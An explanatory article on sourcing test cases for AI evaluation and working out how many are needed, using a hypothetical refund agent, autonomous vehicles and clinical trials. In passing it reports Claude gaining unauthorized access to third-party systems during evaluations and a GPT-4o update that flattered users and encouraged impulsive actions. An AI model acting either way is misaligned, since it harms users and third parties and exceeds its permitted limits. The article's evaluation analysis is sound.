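# Real operation, sampled tasks and designed tasks as sources of test cases for AI systems

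## What the three sources of test cases are

AI evaluation measures how an AI system behaves so that people can decide whether and how to use it. Nearly all AI evaluation uses test cases. A test case consists of one task for the system, the conditions in which the system attempts it, and a way to judge the result. The grader, which judges the result, may be a person, a program or another AI model.

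An evaluator can get test cases by watching the system do real work, drawing tasks from records that represent real work, or constructing tasks for the test. The same system can look good on tasks from one source and bad on tasks from another. The sources also differ in cost and in how much damage a failure can do.

A hypothetical company's customer-support agent handles 200,000 conversations a month. The agent is a language model with access to the company's order records and payment service, and it can issue refunds without anyone's approval. The agent's owner wants to know its answer accuracy to within one percentage point, and whether wrongful refunds, meaning refunds that company policy does not allow, stay below 1 in 10,000 conversations. At this volume, one percentage point is 2,000 conversations a month, and the refund limit is 20 wrongful refunds a month.

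### The quantity that evaluators want

A single conversation is a natural test case here. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a customer-support conversation as an example of a unit of evaluation, along with a single task from a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing systems).

Some kinds of conversation are much more common than others. The usage distribution is the relative frequency with which different tasks reach the system in real use. Suppose that 70% of the company's conversations concern deliveries, 25% concern products and 5% are refund requests. The evaluator also needs a loss, a number that says how badly the agent did in a given conversation. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for refunds it could instead be the sum of money wrongly paid out. What most evaluators want is the average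 of the loss over the usage distribution:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\ell(\pi, x)] = \sum_x P(x)\,\ell(\pi, x)$$

Here π stands for the system, x for a test case, P for the usage distribution and ℓ(π, x) for the loss on that case. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so ℓ(π, x) is an average over repeated attempts. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes performance in the same form, with a score in place of the loss. When the loss can only be 0 or 1, L(π) is a failure rate, the share of cases under a stated distribution in which the system does a specified wrong thing.

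A failure rate means little unless we know the distribution of cases it was measured on. Suppose the agent gives a wrong answer to 2% of delivery questions, 6% of product questions and 20% of refund requests. Over the usage distribution, its failure rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.9%. An evaluator who tests the same agent on equal numbers of the three kinds will get about 9.3%. Both figures are correct, but only the 3.9% is the share of customers who get a wrong answer.

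Nobody can work out the loss for every possible conversation, so evaluators run N test cases and take the mean of the observed losses. That mean estimates L(π) if the cases come from P. If they come from another distribution Q, it estimates the failure rate under Q, and applying that estimate to real use requires a further assumption, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls a linking assumption. As an indication of how far Q can be from P, the paper compares two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a word-based measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts score 0.18 against one another and only 0.057 against the real queries. This gap is a reason to distrust the linking assumption for claims about ordinary users. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks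 resemble real attackers' requests, which matters most for claims about catastrophic misuse.

Q can reasonably differ from P. Burden points out that a task distribution may follow natural frequency or may deliberately concentrate on the cases that matter more. An evaluator who worries about refunds has good reason to test refund requests more often than one time in twenty, as long as nobody reads the result as the failure rate in real use.

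An average also depends on which cases it covers. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error margins because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Similarly, the support agent's 200,000 conversations from last month form a finished set with one true failure rate, which the company could in principle find by grading them all. But the owner has to decide about next month, when customers may ask for other things. Burden holds that evaluation is always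 prediction in this sense, because anyone who calls a system fit for its purpose is predicting that it will do acceptably on tasks it hasn't yet met.

### Operation, sample and design

The survey *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) introduces the three-way division as "task origin", one of the dimensions by which it classifies evaluations. An evaluation can take place in operation, as when engineers test an autonomous vehicle on public roads or researchers measure whether a language model makes human workers more productive. It can use tasks sampled from a distribution that represents real use, such as a sample of journeys for the vehicle. Or evaluators can design the tasks, for example on a test circuit or in a simulated environment.

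Testing the support agent in operation means grading its work while it serves actual customers. Sampled tasks could be 500 conversations picked at random from last month's log. For a designed task, the evaluator might script a customer who demands a refund for a parcel that did arrive, and run the agent on a copy of the order system filled with invented orders. A controlled environment like this, physical or simulated, is called a testbed.

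One of the two reasons Burden and colleagues give for designing tasks is that evaluation in real cases may be difficult, unsafe or unethical. For example, a company would want to know how its agent copes with a skilled fraudster before a real one targets it.

The other reason is that a synthetic task may measure the property of interest more accurately. Burden's earlier paper gives the example of a hypothetical program that cannot tell praise from complaint. Given a film review, it finds the title, looks up the film's average rating online and answers "positive" if the rating is high. It could do quite well on a collection of real reviews, because a review's tone and the film's general reputation tend to go together. Contrast sets, in which researchers make small edits to a review so that the correct label flips, break that connection. The program's answers would stay the same while the correct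 ones changed. Researchers use the word "construct" for the underlying property that a test should measure, in this case the ability to recognise sentiment.

Refunds have the same structure. Suppose that 98% of refund requests are legitimate. An agent that grants every request would decide 98% of them correctly and look excellent on a sample of real requests. But refund requests make up 5% of the traffic, or 10,000 conversations a month, so the agent would grant 200 wrongful refunds a month, ten times the owner's limit. A designed set with equal numbers of valid and invalid requests would reveal the problem, because the agent would score only 50%. That score is good evidence of whether the agent can apply the refund policy, but it doesn't measure how much money the company will lose, which depends on how often invalid requests arrive.

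The sources also differ in cost. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* cites a 2022 figure of $9,337 in fees for running one language model through HELM, a large benchmark suite. When an evaluator monitors a deployed system, the conversations have already happened, so the remaining expense is reviewing and grading them.

Test cases can also be classified in other ways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) first distinguishes inputs from an existing test dataset from inputs supplied by users, including people who interact with the system during the test. It then distinguishes datasets written by experts from those generated by a model. This classification is useful for documenting an evaluation, but it does not establish whether the inputs represent real use, because an existing dataset may be a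 careful sample of traffic or entirely invented. The division into operation, sample and design is more informative for anyone who has to say what a score implies about deployment.

### What evaluators use in practice

Burden and colleagues annotated more than 125 papers and grouped them into six paradigms, or families of studies with similar goals, methods and assumptions. The table shows where the tasks in each paradigm mostly come from. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation", a tradition with roots in software engineering.

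| Paradigm | Main aim | Typical task origin | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems on a standard set of tasks | No characteristic origin | 72 (57%) |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | Design | 18 (14%) |
| Construct-oriented | Measure an underlying ability | Design | 15 (12%) |
| Evals | Find unsafe behaviour | Design | 13 (10%) |
| TEVV | Give assurance that a system stays within bounds | Design and operation | 10 (7.9%) |
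| Real-world impact | Measure the effect of a system on people's work | No characteristic origin | 4 (3.2%) |

Designed tasks are thus typical of four of the six paradigms, including TEVV, which also typically uses real operation. Sampled tasks are typical of none, though individual papers do use them. Real-world impact studies are the smallest group. Burden and colleagues attribute this partly to the ethical and logistical difficulty of experiments with human participants and partly to the slowness of these studies compared with the pace of AI development. Some of these studies have people work through a fixed dataset instead of observing the system in normal use.

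The percentages describe a collection of papers that the four researchers picked for variety, with an emphasis on the last five years. The researchers say benchmarking may be overrepresented, and a few papers count towards more than one paradigm. The 3.2% is therefore weak evidence about the exact share of such studies in the field, but better evidence that they are scarce, because the researchers looked for unusual work.

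Evaluators in the evals and TEVV traditions prefer designed tasks partly because their studies often report the extremes of a system's behaviour instead of its average. For example, one convincing case is enough to show that the support agent can be talked into refunding an order that never existed, regardless of how often customers try it. Most evaluators want the average over the usage distribution, but other quantities are also worth measuring.

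For a larger review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined space of tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Such data can be authentic but unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to handle on paper, so a model's results on it would not predict how the model does with larger numbers.

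### Where a task comes from and what the system's actions can do

Where a task came from and whether the system's actions have real consequences are separate questions, and an evaluator can often decide each one independently. The word "operation" tends to cover both, as when a car on a public road is making a real journey and can also hit somebody.

A system can be tested on real tasks without causing harm. In medicine, researchers often begin with a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Over six months in 2024, a model predicted at each of 1,052 admissions how long the patient would stay. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians, so a bad one could not change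 anyone's treatment, and compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

A designed task can do damage. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems. Anthropic found them by searching the records of cybersecurity evaluations in which the models had unintended access to the internet.

A test in operation, in the strict sense, requires that the system does real work, for or with real people, and that its actions can have real consequences. A silent trial therefore does not qualify, however authentic its cases, and neither do some evaluations with realistic-sounding names. For example, NIST (2025) ran a pilot programme with three levels of testing, one of which, "field testing", examined what happens when human testers use an application in realistic settings. The testers were real people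 typing freely, but the main exercises were designed tasks, in which testers were told to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, for instance. In an opening session the testers could pick any topic, which brings the task closer to ordinary use.

Mixtures of these sources are common. One of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review took shopping tasks from real people and had models carry them out on a mock website, so the requests were genuine but nothing was bought. Replaying a recorded conversation to a new system is also a mixed case, because the customer's later messages respond to the original agent rather than the new system.

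If the support agent's refund tool is connected to the live payment service, a wrongful refund moves real money even when an evaluator invented the customer. Replacing the service with a stand-in that only records the attempt prevents that loss, but when the request is genuine, a human colleague still has to answer the customer.

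## Working out how many test cases a claim needs

The number of test cases needed depends on the form of the claim. The support agent's owner wants an average (accuracy, to within one percentage point) and an upper bound on a rare failure (wrongful refunds, below 1 in 10,000 conversations). If the company later considers a newer version of the agent, it will also want to know the difference between the two versions. Each form of claim has its own formula, and for this agent the number needed ranges from a few thousand conversations to more than a million.

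### Estimating an average

Suppose an evaluator grades n conversations and the agent's true accuracy is a. The estimate will miss a by an amount that varies from sample to sample, and the standard error measures its typical size:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

In about 95% of samples the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, which is why statisticians call that range a 95% confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every evaluation score. To plan a test, set 1.96 standard errors equal to the margin h that the owner will accept, and solve for n:

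$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, a(1-a)}{h^2}$$

With accuracy near 90% and a margin of one point, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0001, or about 3,460 conversations. Halving the margin would quadruple that. The evaluator has to guess a in advance, and n depends on the guess. An accuracy of 96% would need only about 1,475 conversations, while 50%, the worst case, would need 9,604. The formula doesn't include the company's 200,000 monthly conversations, so a company with ten times the traffic would need the same sample.

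The formula assumes that the cases are independent draws from the usage distribution, that the grader is right, and that n is large enough for the normal approximation to hold. A random draw from last month's log comes close to meeting the first assumption, so the owner can estimate the agent's average accuracy without a live experiment. A designed set of 3,460 tasks would give an equally narrow interval, but it would apply only to the designed tasks, and adding more of them wouldn't change that.

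Often the owner only needs to know that accuracy is above some threshold. The number of test cases required then depends on how far above the threshold the system really is. *KinyaMed* (2026) plans a test for a classifier that must catch at least 91% of critical cases. For a classifier that really catches 95% to have an 80% chance of passing, the test needs 365 critical cases. It needs 1,535 if the true figure is 93%, and 145 if it is 97%. The paper uses exact binomial intervals because the normal approximation fails for rates close to 0 or 1.

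### Comparing two systems

Suppose the company wants to detect a one-percentage-point difference between two versions of the agent, both near 90% accuracy. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call power. If each version serves different customers, the company needs about 14,100 conversations per version.

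Running both versions on the same tasks is cheaper, because some tasks are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Miller gives the formula for this paired design:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta}{\delta}\right)^2 V, \qquad V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}$$

Here δ is the difference to detect, and the two z values, 1.96 and 0.84 in this example, are set by the accepted risks. V is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on a task. It includes ω², the variance across tasks of the difference between their average scores. The σ² terms are the random variation between repeated attempts at one task, and K is the number of attempts per task, here the same for both systems. If the systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of tasks to about 7,100. In Miller's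 own example, detecting a three-point difference with no variation between attempts takes 969 questions.

Repeating each question also makes smaller differences detectable. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further attempts would gain little, because they don't reduce ω².

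Neither saving is available in live operation, because a customer brings a problem once, to one version of the agent. Sampled or designed tasks are therefore better for comparisons, since an evaluator can give them to both versions as many times as the budget allows. A company that compares many versions also has to allow for some coming out ahead by luck. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for this across every pair of models, not only the pairs the user wants to report.

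### Bounding a rare failure

A few thousand conversations provide little evidence about wrongful refunds. If wrongful refunds occurred at the owner's limit of 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 3,460 would contain none about 70% of the time.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent conversations without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. The evaluator wants this to be small, say 5%, for any agent at or above the limit, so that a clean record would be surprising from a bad agent:

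$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1−p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the agent needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

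A good agent can fail this test. If its true rate of wrongful refunds is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the limit, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without one. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to such an agent.

| Wrongful refunds allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that an agent five times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
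| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 93% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. If an evaluator plans for 30,000 clean conversations, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,400, a bad agent gets two chances to pass, and the risk of passing it rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The grader's accuracy matters more here than it does for an average. If a grader catches only 70% of wrongful refunds, the agent looks better than it is, and supporting the same claim would take a clean run of about 43,000 conversations. But only conversations that ended in a refund can count as failures, and the payment log shows which ones did. If refund requests are 5% of traffic, reviewers may need to read only about 1,500 of the 30,000 conversations.

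This company receives 30,000 conversations in under five days, so live operation could easily supply the test cases. Whether it should depends on how much harm a failure does. Since n is 3/p, a system that fails at exactly the limiting rate p will fail about three times during the test, whatever p is. Three wrongful refunds are acceptable for what the test reveals, but if each failure killed someone, about three people would die. The evaluator would then want cases in which the system's actions have no real consequences, or a method that samples likely failures more heavily and weights the results to correct for it.

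### Customers who come back and tasks from one template

All of these counts assume independent cases. A customer who contacts the company five times about the same missing parcel supplies less information than five strangers do, because if the agent misunderstands the problem once it will probably misunderstand it again. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which related cases raise the required number:

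$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r$$

Here m is the number of test conversations per customer and r is the correlation between the scores of two conversations with the same customer. If m is 5 and r is 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the accuracy estimate needs about 6,230 conversations from about 1,250 customers instead of 3,460 independent ones.

Miller applied this correction to language-model evaluation and showed how large it can be. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the naive calculation gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for shared passages raised it to 1.34. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

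The remedy is to spread the test over more people. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the margin of error for 400 texts, 90% performance and a correlation of 0.1. It is 4.3 points with ten texts per person and 9.3 points with fifty. A random draw from a large log already spreads the test widely. Even if every customer of the support company had five conversations a month, a sample of 3,460 out of 200,000 would rarely include the same person twice. The problem returns when an evaluator takes whole customer histories or a continuous block of live traffic.

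Designed tasks are more exposed to this problem, since evaluators often produce them in bulk from a few patterns. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants with different names and numbers. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the ten-template case, the usual 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only about half the time.

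The correlation differs greatly between kinds of task. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for variants of one mathematics template but only 0.037 for SWE-bench Verified programming tasks from one code repository. An evaluator therefore needs an estimate for the kind of task being used, which earlier results can supply. Qiu used results from ten earlier systems to predict, to within about 3%, the typical effect of concentrating 40 programming tasks in two or more repositories. The test's own data are a poor substitute for earlier results when its tasks come from few sources. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the standard correction, which tends to understate the error when there are fewer.

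For the support agent, 30,000 scripted refund conversations built from 40 fraud scripts would count as much closer to 40 cases than to 30,000. *KinyaMed* acknowledges the same limitation in its own data, which its makers generated from a small set of seed phrases.

### The RAND calculation for autonomous vehicles

The rule of three became well known in AI safety through *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a test case, the rule requires 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, though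 commercial fleets have since driven many times that.

Even this is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes a perfect record. A car that is really 20% safer than human drivers would expect 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only about a 9% chance of finishing without one. To show that such a car is safer, the test has to run long enough to tell two similar rates apart:

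$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the car's. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so a small improvement is very expensive to prove. With 95% confidence and 80% power, a 20% improvement takes Kalra and Paddock to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because the calculation treats the human rate as fixed and exactly known. In fact it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

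Comparing the refund agent with human staff also takes far more cases than putting a simple bound on its error rate. If staff make wrongful refunds in 1 in 10,000 conversations, showing that the agent does so 20% less often takes about 1.24 million conversations, or six months of traffic, compared with 30,000 for the simple bound.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through road tests alone and also need other methods, such as simulation and scenario testing. They applied this conclusion to injuries as well as deaths, but injury claims require far fewer miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers, although showing a 20% improvement would still take 161 million miles. Real operation can therefore supply enough cases to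 test claims about frequent harms long before it can do so for the rarest ones.

### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Software engineers had this argument about aircraft two decades earlier. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

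Engineers who repair software as they test it can extrapolate from its falling failure rate, but they may still face an impractically long wait because the remaining bugs are the ones that rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli fitted such trends to data from six programs. For one program, the trend implied that 23 bugs had to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

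Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead us to expect. For an observer who starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion clean hours require observing a billion first. By the same formula, a support agent with 30,000 clean conversations has only a 13% chance of handling the next month's 200,000 without a wrongful refund. That is compatible with the owner's limit of 20 a month, but it is a poor basis for promising none.

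Butler and Finelli found an exception that matters for AI agents. A system is much easier to assess if it receives inputs rarely in service but testers can run it quickly. If it gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. An evaluator can also run a support agent on recorded or invented conversations far faster than customers arrive. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulated environment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. Ten million simulated conversations can support a bound of about 3 in 10 million on the failure rate with simulated customers, even if an unnoticed error in the simulator hides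 a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 real conversations.

They also rejected a common reading of their work, that testing can never support claims beyond a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can collect. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

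### Using what is already known

The rule of three takes no account of what was known about the system before the test. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updating it with the results. But with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior.

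Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed for autonomous vehicles, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is already at or below some ambitious engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. After n cases without a failure, the confidence c that the rate is no worse than the required bound p is at least

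$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The least favourable prior puts the prior confidence exactly at ε and the remaining probability just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. A 90% prior confidence that the system meets a goal 100 times better than human drivers reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

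Applied to the support agent, with a goal of one wrongful refund in a million conversations, the formula gives these counts:

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 10% | 51,900 |

The 90% therefore needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. For refunds, this might be a short program between the agent and the payment service that rejects any payment the order record doesn't support. Designed tasks can also help, because failure-free simulated operation can raise the prior confidence, though it cannot replace a sample of real use.

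A good track record is weaker support than it may seem. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an observer who starts from ignorance and sees a development method succeed n times out of n should expect success next time with probability (n+1)/(n+2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes on comparable projects, with no failures. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining such evidence with testing helps, but thought it would still fall far short of the most extreme requirements. Similarly, in conservative Bayesian inference, no amount of failure-free operation will support a claim better than the goal ε.

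The method also requires many more test cases after a single failure. Suppose the assessor holds the 90% belief and assumes that the true rate cannot be below 1 in 100 million. One wrongful refund then raises the requirement from 7,500 conversations to about 100,000, roughly twice what the ordinary calculation requires after one failure. This happens because the failure is evidence against the belief that had shortened the test. Correlated failures complicate the calculation further, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the chance of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown.

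Live operation keeps producing evidence after release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys a vehicle in stages and uses the safe operation so far to justify the next stage. But the evidence applies directly only to the version that produced it. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles and ask how many more its successor must drive. The successor needs no extra miles if the assessor is certain that it is no less safe, 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and 170 million at 80% confidence. The last figure is higher than the original's because the original had strong prior evidence of its own, while the case for the successor rests on its presumed resemblance to the original. A support agent may get a new underlying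 model several times a year, and each time its owner has to decide how many of the earlier clean conversations still count.

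## Testing a system in real operation

In live operation, the test cases are the tasks that users actually bring to the system. Evaluators can also see what happens afterwards, such as whether a customer believes the answer or writes back the next day. But failures affect real people. Evaluators can limit the harm by starting with a procedure that exposes nobody to these failures, and exposing more people only when the results justify it.

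| Procedure | What the evaluator observes | Who bears the risk | What the results can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | What the system would have done on live cases | Nobody directly, though the system processes real people's data | How often single outputs are wrong |
| Staged release | Real actions and their early effects on a small share of users | Those users and the operator | Whether serious failures are frequent |
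| A/B test | Differences between randomly assigned groups of users | Users, possibly without knowing it | The effect of a new version on whatever the operator records |
| Randomised trial | The results of people's work, or patients' health | Participants, usually with their consent | The effect of the system on those results |
| Monitoring after release | Whatever the operator records at full scale | Everyone the system affects | Failure rates, including fairly rare ones |

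### Silent trials

In a silent trial of the support agent, human staff would keep answering customers while the agent drafted its own replies and refund decisions in the background. Reviewers could check those decisions against the refund policy. The agent could process all of the company's traffic without paying out any money. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure, the shadowing study, in which evaluators can see the system's outputs but nobody acts on them directly.

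Silent trials work well when the system produces one output per case, like the length-of-stay predictions at Great Ormond Street. They are harder to use for conversations. Suppose the agent would have asked a customer for a photograph of a damaged parcel, but the human colleague didn't. A fraudster might have given up or sent a fake, but the trial can't show how the customer would have responded.

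A silent trial also leaves out how people react to the outputs. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and return a green, yellow or red alert. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a period in which half of the clinicians had the tool. For the other half it ran silently, so Penda knew which alerts they would have seen.

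At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were often missing or ignoring them. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began coaching clinicians, the share fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Running the tool only silently could have shown how good the alerts were, but not that clinicians were missing or ignoring them.

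### Staged release and stopping rules

An agent exactly at the limit would make about three real wrongful refunds in 30,000 conversations, which is under five days of full traffic. The support company can afford that, but it doesn't know in advance that the agent is anywhere near the limit. An agent that grants every request would make about 30 wrongful refunds in the same number of conversations.

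The damage also depends on how quickly somebody notices. If an audit takes a week to find the problem, the agent that grants everything would make about 47 wrongful refunds at full traffic, which is about 6,700 conversations a day. In a staged release that gives it only 5% of the traffic, it would make two or three, but it would take three months to handle 30,000 conversations.

A stopping rule sets in advance which results will end the release. For example, the company might withdraw the agent at the third wrongful refund. The agent that grants everything would reach three after about 3,000 conversations on average, while an agent with a wrongful refund rate one-fifth of the limit would have a 2% chance of reaching three within 30,000 conversations. Because the number of failures can only rise, checking after every conversation produces no more false alarms than checking once at the end.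 But an average such as accuracy can rise or fall, so an evaluator who checks it every day will eventually see a bad value by chance.

An agent can pass the rule without meeting the limit. An agent exactly at the limit has a 42% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations with two or fewer wrongful refunds. To support the owner's claim while allowing two wrongful refunds, the company would need 63,000 conversations.

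Penda also introduced AI Consult in stages. Its staff first audited 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version and found no unsafe responses. By the rule of three, the rate of unsafe responses could still have been as high as about 3%. Penda then gave a redesigned version to half of its clinicians and used the first month to learn and make repairs. During that month, staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool had become too slow to be useful, partly because its response time grew with the number of simultaneous requests. Testing before release had not revealed this, and a very small first stage might not reveal it either, because it generates few simultaneous requests.

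An independent committee often decides whether to stop a medical trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a later randomised trial of AI Consult in which a safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients. The board could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial, and the researchers had to report every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours of learning of it.

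### A/B tests and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version, so the version explains any difference too large to be due to chance. If the support company gave each of two versions 10% of its traffic, it could detect a one-point difference in accuracy in about three weeks. It should assign customers rather than conversations, because otherwise the same person could use both versions, and a bad experience with one could affect how they respond to the other.

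An A/B test can only find differences in what the company measures. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed datasets, had generally looked good, and that users in a small A/B test had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to release the update because users had responded well.

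OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, its staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days was long enough to expose many people to the problem.

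The A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. The update included a new training reward based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the training pushed the model towards winning users' approval, which the test then measured. A larger A/B test would have measured approval more precisely and made the update look even better. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the test, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users preferred the new version.

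The remedy is to decide before the test which harms matter and to measure them separately. OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking a release over qualitative doubts even when A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give feedback. Those users will have agreed to take part, but they may differ from other users.

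The support company could make the same mistake. Customers like getting refunds, so an agent that grants every request might well get higher satisfaction ratings than a careful one. Auditing the refunds in both groups would quickly reveal the problem. In 14,100 conversations, the agent that grants every request would make about 14 wrongful refunds, compared with one or two for an agent at the limit. A short A/B test could not detect smaller differences in refund errors.

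### METR's trials with software developers

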